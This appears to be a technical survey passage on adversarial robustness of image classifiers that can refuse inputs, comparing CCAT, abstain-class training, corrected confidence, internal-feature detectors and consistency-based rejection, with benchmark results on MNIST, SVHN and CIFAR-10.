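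CCAT's advantage on MNIST mostly survived the stronger attacks at an L∞ budget of 0.4, but the classifier this result implies is worse than existing ones. The converse makes the result even less surprising. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 87.2% accuracy at 0.3 under the strongest attack in the 2019 comparison. If that figure is right, an inefficient detector built from the network would be equally robust at 0.6. Adversarial training with a confidence threshold failed on every image at 0.4, but this may reflect the use of confidence as a rejection rule more than what such networks learn.

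The CIFAR-10 result in L2 implied an accuracy more than twice that of the 2019 network, but by 2021 a better classifier had made that accuracy unexceptional. The result is still wrong, because the L∞ attacks already show that the true error is at least about 65%.

### The MNIST result at an L2 distance of 3

Only CCAT's L2 result on MNIST fails the test. After the adjustment, it implies a classifier with about 98.5% accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.5, while the table gives 83.4% for a network trained on L2 attacks. Three different attacks on that network gave figures within 0.2 points of each other, so the 83.4% is probably close to correct.

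Tramèr's 2022 comparison used a classifier with 72% accuracy under attack at a distance of 2.1, which is close to the 2019 network's 67.6% at 2.0. A later classifier may have done better than both, but CCAT's result would mean cutting the error at a distance of 1.5 from about 17% to 1.5%, with a network that wasn't trained on L2 attacks.

L2 robustness on MNIST has also disappeared under better attacks before. Mądry and colleagues' L∞-trained network had seemed to resist L2 changes as large as 4.5, but *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) found that small changes fooled it about as easily as they fooled an undefended network. The 2019 attack confirmed this. At a distance of 1.5, the network kept 77.0% accuracy against PGD with 100 restarts but only 12.2% against the 2019 attack, which reduced it to 0% at 2.5. *Scaling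 up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports that PGD overstated L2 robustness on MNIST by as much as 50.4 points.

Stutz and colleagues used other attacks as well as PGD, but none of their L2 attacks made the CCAT network accept a wrong label for a digit it had classified correctly. The 0.3% consists entirely of mistakes on clean images.

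Measuring the L2 lengths of the successful L0 examples would be an easy way to check whether the L2 attacks missed errors that another attack had already found. By changing up to 15 pixels, the L0 attacks fooled CCAT on about one digit in seven. Any successful change to nine or fewer pixels has an L2 length of at most 3, so it would also count as a successful L2 attack. A successful change to all 15 pixels would count too, unless the squared change averaged more than 0.6 per pixel.

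The most likely explanation is that the L2 attacks were too weak, but Chen and colleagues retested only L∞, so this remains unconfirmed. CCAT may still have some L2 robustness on MNIST. A true error of 17% at a distance of 3 would be in line with the best classifier in the table and far below the 81.5% that Stutz and colleagues measured for adversarial training.

### What the reduction leaves open

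Doubling the distance can make a large difference, although Tramèr concludes that an option to reject doesn't help robustness, or at least not much. The CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79% accuracy at 4/255, 59% at 10/255 and 44% at 13/255. An inefficient detector built from it would have 59% accuracy at 20/255, where the classifier would have at most 44%. At 8/255 the detector would have 79%, while CCAT had 27.7% in Chen and colleagues' tests, so the theorem doesn't explain CCAT's low accuracy at that distance.

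The gain is smaller if the detector also has to label slightly changed images correctly. Suppose it may not reject anything within a share α of the budget. Chen and colleagues proved, for two classes, a result that covers this case. With the best choice of rejection margin, a classifier needs to be robust at the following distance to give such a detector:

$$\epsilon' = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\epsilon$$

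They also showed that no better general guarantee is possible. The distance is Tramèr's ε/2 when α = 0, and rejection no longer helps when α = 1. With α = 0.05, the distance is 0.525ε, so tolerating the smallest changes makes little difference in principle. No general limit on detectors therefore forces CCAT to reject these small changes.

The argument also depends on how the attacker's changes combine. With adversarial frames, the attacker can set the border pixels to anything, so two changes in a row achieve no more than one. The search can then cover every possible border without leaving the set of allowed changes, and a detector that is robust to frames therefore gives a classifier that is just as robust to them. This makes sense, because a classifier can ignore the border. The proof doesn't apply to small patches that can appear anywhere because, as Tramèr points out, the usual measure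 of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

Finally, the reduction applies only to inputs within ε of a clean image, which have a correct label to recover. Inputs far from all real images, such as optimised noise, have no correct label, so a classifier that must always choose a label can't handle them properly, however robust it is near real digits. Schott and colleagues found that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network gave confident labels to unrecognisable images, and argued that ordinary networks offer little control over such inputs. Their own classifier learns a separate model of what each digit looks like, and its probabilities become uniform when an input fits none of them. CCAT rejected every optimised noise image, and the reduction gives no reason to doubt that result, though a stronger search might still find noise that CCAT accepts.

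## Do other ways of training a classifier to refuse work better?

CCAT flattens the ordinary class probabilities on perturbed inputs and refuses any input whose confidence falls below a threshold, so it needs no separate output for refusing. Other researchers have added an output for refusal, trained a second output to correct the confidence, looked for unusual signals inside the network, or checked whether the label survives a further small change to the input. In tests by Chen and colleagues, only the last of these, which is their own method, clearly beat a plain confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network.

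### An extra class for "don't know"

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, trained a network with an extra "abstain" class next to the ordinary ones. They call the method combined abstention robustness learning (CARL). If p_y is the probability of the correct class and p_a that of the abstain class, one version of the loss on a perturbed image is

$$-\log\,(p_y + p_a)$$

With ten ordinary classes and the abstain class, compare three possible outputs:

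| Network's output on a perturbed image | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.90 on the abstain class, 0.01 on each other class | 0.09 |
| 0.90 on the correct class, 0.01 on each other class | 0.09 |
| 0.90 on one wrong class, 0.01 on each other class | 3.91 |

The network can therefore either label a perturbed image correctly or refuse it, whichever is easier to learn. But CCAT trains the network to refuse heavily perturbed images, because a confident label on one has the same high loss whether it is right or wrong.

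The full loss is the loss above multiplied by a weight λ, plus the usual cross-entropy on clean images and a term that smooths the network. This λ is unrelated to CCAT's. A larger λ makes the network refuse more often.

Laidlaw and Feizi found it hard to design a good attack for training. Directly maximising the loss led to gradient masking, and a network trained against one attack tended to be weak against another, so they switched between attacks at random. Large steps also jumped over narrow gaps between the region the network labels correctly and the region it refuses, so they reduced the step size during each attack.

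They compared CARL with a simpler rule that refuses any input for which an attack finds a different label within a set distance. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The last column is the share of images that an attacker can get accepted with a wrong label.

| Method | Clean, correct | Clean, refused | Accepted with wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no refusals | 77.1 | 0.0 | 50.9 |
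| Nearby-label rule, distance 4/255 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 29.2 |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 82.1 | 3.7 | 55.2 |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 68.1 | 30.0 | 35.8 |
| CARL, other loss, λ = 1/2 | 64.4 | 34.3 | 28.2 |

The method in the last row uses the product of −log p_y and −log p_a as its loss. It beats the nearby-label rule by only 1.5 points on clean images and 1.0 point under attack. But on MNIST, CARL's error under attack was less than half the rule's, at the same clean error.

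CARL didn't do well when it refused few clean images. With 3.7% refused, its robust accuracy with detection must be between 41.1% and 44.8%, depending on how far the refused images overlap with the attackable ones, compared with 49.1% for the adversarially trained network that never refused. In the other rows, CARL had lower error but refused about a third of clean images.

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that this kind of trade-off exists in a two-class problem no matter how the designer chooses the region to refuse. It is therefore useful to compare methods by how much robustness each gains for a given number of refusals.

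### A guarantee for the abstain class

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, also used an abstain class, but trained the network so that they could prove its robustness. Their proof uses interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each part of the network can take when every pixel's value can change by any amount within the budget.

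Suppose a unit multiplies one input by 2 and another by −1 and adds the results. If the inputs are 0.5 and 0.4, the output is 0.6. If each input can vary by 0.03, the output can vary by 2 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.03 = 0.09, so it lies between 0.51 and 0.69. The method passes these ranges from layer to layer. An image is safe if, for each wrong class, the correct class or the abstain class scores higher throughout the allowed range.

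No attack can break this guarantee, but the ranges become wider than necessary as they pass through the layers, and training a network to keep them narrow reduces its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues guaranteed an error of at most 63.63% at 8/255 and 67.92% at 16/255, with errors on clean images of 55.6% and 66.37%. Doubling the allowed perturbation added only about four points to the guaranteed error, but both networks got most clean images wrong.

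*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to several abstain classes, since one class may not capture every kind of attacked image. Adding classes alone didn't help, because the network assigned all the attacked images to a few of them. Adding a term that spreads the images across the classes raised guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 5% over a single abstain class. Of the four approaches, only this one offers proof, and its main weakness is still its accuracy on clean images.

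### A second output that corrects the confidence

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang and colleagues start from what they call true confidence, the probability that the network gives to the correct class. If a network gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.7 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat", its confidence is 0.7 but its true confidence is 0.2.

True confidence is the probability a classifier assigns to the correct class. When the classifier gives its predicted label a probability above one half, true confidence perfectly separates right predictions from wrong ones. It is above one half if the prediction is right and below one half if the prediction is wrong, since a wrong label leaves less than half of the probability for the correct class. But nobody can calculate true confidence without knowing the correct class.

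The method trains a small additional network to estimate it. This network takes the classifier's internal features and outputs a factor A between 0 and 1, and the corrected confidence is

$$c_{\text{corrected}}(x) = c(x)\,A(x)$$

For the cat picture, the ideal factor is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, which lowers the confidence from 0.7 to 0.2. For a correctly labelled image, the ideal factor is 1. Training pulls the corrected confidence toward the true confidence on adversarial examples, while the classifier is trained adversarially as usual. The extra network is small and reuses most of the classifier's computation, so it adds little computation at test time.

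The separation can also stay perfect when A has some error. For example, if A is within 0.1 of its ideal value, the separation is perfect for every input with a confidence above 0.556. But a designer can't check how close A is to its ideal value on a new input, and an attacker can try to fool A as well as the classifier.

In practice, the correction achieved little of the improvement possible with true confidence. Pang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD and set each threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified inputs. The network's accuracy on accepted inputs was 57.2% with ordinary confidence, 58.4% with corrected confidence and 88.8% with true confidence.

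Pang and colleagues also object that CCAT's training controls the probability of the correct class, but its threshold applies to the largest probability, and the two differ whenever the predicted label is wrong. Adding the correction to a CCAT network helped somewhat, raising the share of accepted labels that were correct from 92.4% to 94.1% on clean images.

Their results may also help explain why the 2023 attack on CCAT was so effective. Of the labels that CCAT accepted, 51.7% were correct under 100-step PGD at 8/255, but only 34.2% were correct under an attack that targets the classes separately. For TRADES with a confidence threshold, the figure fell only from 57.6% to 53.7%. This supports the idea that attacks on CCAT need a separate run for each wrong class, although the two attacks may have differed in other ways.

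### Unusual features inside the network

In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) left an ordinary network unchanged and examined the outputs of its intermediate layers. The last layer may classify an attacked image as a dog even when the image's features in earlier layers look nothing like those of dogs.

Their method needs no adversarial examples for training. It trains a separate classifier on the features from each of three layers, and another that combines the results into a score for each class. The classifiers are support vector machines with a radial basis function kernel, so an input's score for a class falls as its features move away from those of the training images in that class. The method refuses an input if no class scores above a threshold.

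Sotgiu and colleagues set the threshold to refuse 10% of clean images and designed an L2 attack that lowers the correct class's score while raising a wrong class's. They ran the attack with several step sizes, each double the last, to keep it from getting stuck. Their defense did better than an earlier version that used only the last layer. With larger perturbations, though, attacked images became indistinguishable from genuine ones even in the inner layers' features.

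This failure is understandable because the score falls with distance between features, and an attacker who knows the network can choose pixels that produce the desired features. Chen and colleagues didn't include the method in their comparison. Pang and colleagues tested related detectors on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and ordinary confidence did better than all of them. Under attack, 54.9% of the labels accepted by the local intrinsic dimensionality detector were correct, compared with 57.3% for confidence, even though the attack targeted only the classifier.

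### Does the label survive another small change?

Chen and colleagues call their method consistent prediction-based rejection. It works with any existing classifier and handles each input as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the input and note the label.
2. Starting from the input, take a fixed number of PGD steps that lower the probability of that label, without moving any pixel value by more than a set radius.
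3. Run the classifier on the result. If the label is the same, output it. If the label has changed, refuse the input.

The rule refuses inputs close to the classifier's decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. An attacked image has usually only just crossed this boundary, while a clean image is often some distance from it. Laidlaw and Feizi's simpler rule works the same way, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge it as a predecessor.

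The attacker must now push the image past the boundary by more than the radius to get a wrong label accepted. On CIFAR-10 the radius was 0.0055, or 1.4 grey levels. If the check were exact, an attacker with a budget of 8 grey levels would have to reach a wrong label within 6.6 levels and use the rest to move far enough past the boundary.

On MNIST the radius was 0.1, a third of the training budget. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 therefore had to find a wrong label within 0.3, where adversarial training had already protected the network. This probably explains why the check did so well on MNIST at the larger budget.

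A larger radius stops more attacks but refuses more clean images. Laidlaw and Feizi give a simple formula for this trade-off. Let F(r) be the share of clean images that the classifier mislabels, or could mislabel after a change of at most r. With an exact check of radius γ and an attack budget of ε,

$$\text{clean error} = F(\gamma) \qquad\qquad \text{accepted with wrong label} \le F(\epsilon-\gamma)$$

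Clean error here includes refusals. Chen and colleagues' rule refused 30.1% of clean CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 4/255. They chose a radius about a third as large, at which the rule refused 9.6%.

The check adds computation to each prediction. With ten PGD steps, it needs ten forward and ten backward passes, plus two forward passes to read the labels, for a total of 22, compared with one for a confidence threshold. On MNIST, where the check used 20 steps, it needed 42 passes.

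### Results under the same attacks

Chen and colleagues retrained the abstain-class and corrected-confidence methods and attacked them along with their own. For each method, they combined AutoAttack with attacks designed around its rejection rule. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, in percent except for the last column. "Seen" and "doubled" are the robust accuracy with detection at L∞ budgets of 8/255 and 16/255, respectively.

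| Method | Seen | Doubled | Clean, refused | Clean, accepted and correct | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain class | 46.7 | 9.5 | 2.1 | 86.3 | 1 |
| Corrected confidence | 48.8 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 78.6 | about 1 |
| Consistency check, adversarial training | 56.7 | 17.1 | 9.6 | 80.5 | 22 |
| Consistency check, TRADES | 57.1 | 21.9 | 9.6 | 78.0 | 22 |

All four did better than CCAT, which had 27.7% at the seen budget and 8.8% at the doubled one. But at the seen budget, the abstain class and corrected confidence did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold, which had 50.0%. At the doubled budget, where adversarial training had 10.5%, the three were within two points of each other. The consistency check is about seven points ahead of thresholded adversarial training at the seen budget, more than sampling error is likely to explain. The other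 two datasets give a similar picture:

| Method | SVHN, seen | SVHN, doubled | MNIST, seen | MNIST, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain class | 33.8 | 9.7 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Corrected confidence | 44.8 | 11.5 | 91.2 | 0.0 |
| Consistency check, adversarial training | 55.8 | 14.7 | 96.1 | 90.4 |
| Consistency check, TRADES | 62.0 | 18.7 | 95.8 | 86.7 |

On MNIST at the larger budget, where CCAT's 75.5% had been its one clear success, the consistency check did better still.

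These results come from researchers comparing their own method with its rivals. They trained the abstain class with PGD instead of interval bound propagation, so the test doesn't cover the guaranteed version. They also trained each network only once. The corrected confidence was built on ordinary adversarial training, so the fair comparison is with the consistency check with 56.7%, not the one with 57.1%.

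The retrained network almost never used the abstain class, so the class could hardly help. The network refused no clean images on MNIST or SVHN, and attacks that tried to cause refusals made no difference to its total loss. Its training loss includes the ordinary adversarial loss, which penalizes any answer but the correct label on every perturbed image, so training may have done little to encourage abstaining. CARL's loss has no such term. CARL wasn't in this comparison, but Pang and colleagues tested it and found that it too did worse than a confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network.

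The consistency check needs the most careful attacks because its decision depends on a search, run inside the classifier, that has no usable gradient. Chen and colleagues ran the exact search when evaluating a point, but calculated the gradient as if the search had returned its starting point. The attack looked for inputs where the same wrong label is highly probable both before and after the search.

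On CIFAR-10 with TRADES, robust accuracy was 57.2% under this attack and 57.4% under an attack that ignored the check. Either the check hides little from an attacker, or the approximate gradient adds little to the attack. An evaluation by other researchers would help settle which, because many defenses have survived their designers' attacks and later failed.

The result at least passes the plausibility test from Tramèr's reduction. A robust accuracy of 57.1% at 8/255 implies that a classifier can reach the same robust accuracy at 4/255, and existing classifiers already do much better at that radius.

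### Which inputs does the check refuse?

The consistency check largely avoids CCAT's tendency to refuse slightly changed inputs. When refusals of images changed by up to 5% of the budget count as errors, CCAT's total loss on CIFAR-10 rises to 1.000. The loss for TRADES with the consistency check stays at 0.429, because a tiny change moves few images close enough to the boundary for the check to refuse them.

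Larger changes can still cause many refusals, especially on MNIST, where the radius is large. If every refusal counts as an error, the TRADES version has an accuracy of at most 0.4% against an attacker using the full budget of 0.3, compared with 89.3% for the same network without the check. On CIFAR-10, where the radius is much smaller, accuracy is at most 45.9% with the check and 48.7% without it. An application that needs an answer even for heavily altered digits is better off without the check.

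### Softened labels without rejection

A designer can also soften the labels in adversarial training and still require the classifier to answer every time. Soft targets don't have to reduce robustness, as long as the correct class keeps the highest probability. With ten classes and a weight of 0.8 on the correct label, the target is 0.82 for the correct class and 0.02 for each other class, so a network that matches it always gives the right answer. In CCAT's target, by contrast, the correct class has no lead when the perturbation uses the full budget.

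TRADES uses soft targets in effect. Its penalty pulls the prediction on a perturbed image toward the network's own prediction on the clean one, which is soft whenever the network is unsure. Without rejection, Chen and colleagues measured these accuracies in percent:

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | SVHN, clean | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
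| Adversarial, hard labels | 98.8 | 84.7 | 92.6 | 45.1 | 84.8 | 47.6 |
| TRADES | 99.1 | 89.3 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 82.1 | 48.7 |

TRADES was more robust on all three datasets, but the training setups differed in other ways too, so the soft targets may not be the reason for the difference in robustness.

Unlike TRADES, the exponential formula that Stutz and colleagues tried in 2019 sets a target that depends on how far the attack moved the image. On CIFAR-10, this target gives the correct class a much higher probability than any other class throughout the perturbation budget. Without rejection, however, a network trained this way was much less robust than one trained with hard labels. Softening the label with distance therefore brought no benefit on CIFAR-10 unless the network could also refuse.

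Soft labels also make robustness harder to measure. Dividing all the logits by 10 turns the 4, 2 and 1 of the earlier example into 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The confidence drops from 0.844 to 0.391, but the predicted label stays the same for every input, so the network is exactly as robust as before. An attack that relies on differences between probabilities may still fail.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found that extremely overconfident or underconfident text classifiers can seem more robust than they are. Dividing the logits by a constant fitted on a validation set before the attack revealed this in the overconfident classifiers. It worked less well on the underconfident ones, where the right divisor lies between 0 and 1 and is harder to find. It therefore makes sense to try several divisors when testing a network trained on soft labels.

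### Adversarial training already lowers confidence

Ordinary adversarial training already achieves part of what CCAT aims for. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with normally trained networks of the same architectures. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less confident in their mistakes, even on clean images. Under PGD attacks, the normally trained CIFAR-10 networks were more confident in their wrong predictions than in their correct ones.

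Grabinski and colleagues also report an average calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for normal training and 0.19 for adversarial training. The 0.67 figure is hard to believe. Normally trained networks usually label over 90% of these images correctly, so an error that large would mean they were badly underconfident, which is the opposite of the main finding. The comparison of confidence on mistakes doesn't depend on this figure.

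Some researchers suggest using the confidence of adversarially trained networks to reject mistakes, but their attacks didn't aim for confident wrong labels. Against attacks that did, Chen and colleagues found that a confidence threshold raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 only from 47.6% to 50.0%. Lower average confidence therefore helps mainly against attackers who ignore the threshold.

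### Robust accuracy without rejection in 2026

Classifiers that always answer have improved considerably. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks them by their accuracy under AutoAttack and any stronger attack that researchers report. In a copy of its CIFAR-10 table on Carlini's website, from about 2024, the top network has 71.07% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.27% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a larger network by Bartoldson and colleagues held first place by June 2026, so the best result is now above 71%.

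That is well above the 57.1% of the best rejection method in the 2023 comparison, but the leading networks are very large, and those at the top of the 2024 table trained on 50 million extra synthetic images. Small networks are still improving too. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raises the robust accuracy of a small adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 by 4.99 points without refusals. By comparison, the consistency check added 8 to 9 points to the networks in Chen and colleagues' tests.

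The check can also be added to a stronger classifier. If the 2024 leader really has 71% robust accuracy at 8/255, an exact check with a radius of 8/255 would give it 71% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255. Chen and colleagues measured 21.9% at that size. The check would also refuse the 22% of clean images that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly. A PGD search would miss some nearby label changes, so the real result under attack would be worse.

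Robust classifiers still lose clean accuracy. The robust CIFAR-10 classifiers tested in *VanillaBench* (2026) had clean accuracies between 82% and 94%, compared with 99.44% for its normally trained reference network. The loss remained substantial when robust and normally trained networks had the same architecture. Harder datasets are also much further from being solved. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top entry on RobustBench has a best known robust accuracy of 42.66%.

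Progress at one budget in one norm doesn't solve the problem CCAT set out to address. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points for ten networks from the L∞ leaderboard, so robustness still carries over poorly to other norms. Chen and colleagues tested only L∞ attacks with larger budgets as unseen attacks, so their results don't show whether the consistency check helps against attacks in other norms.

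Pang and colleagues tested an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, using PGD that targeted only the classifier. Of the accepted labels, 69.1% were correct for adversarial training with a confidence threshold, 70.2% with corrected confidence, and 67.1% for CCAT. At this small budget, CCAT had no advantage even against a norm that wasn't used to train any of the three.
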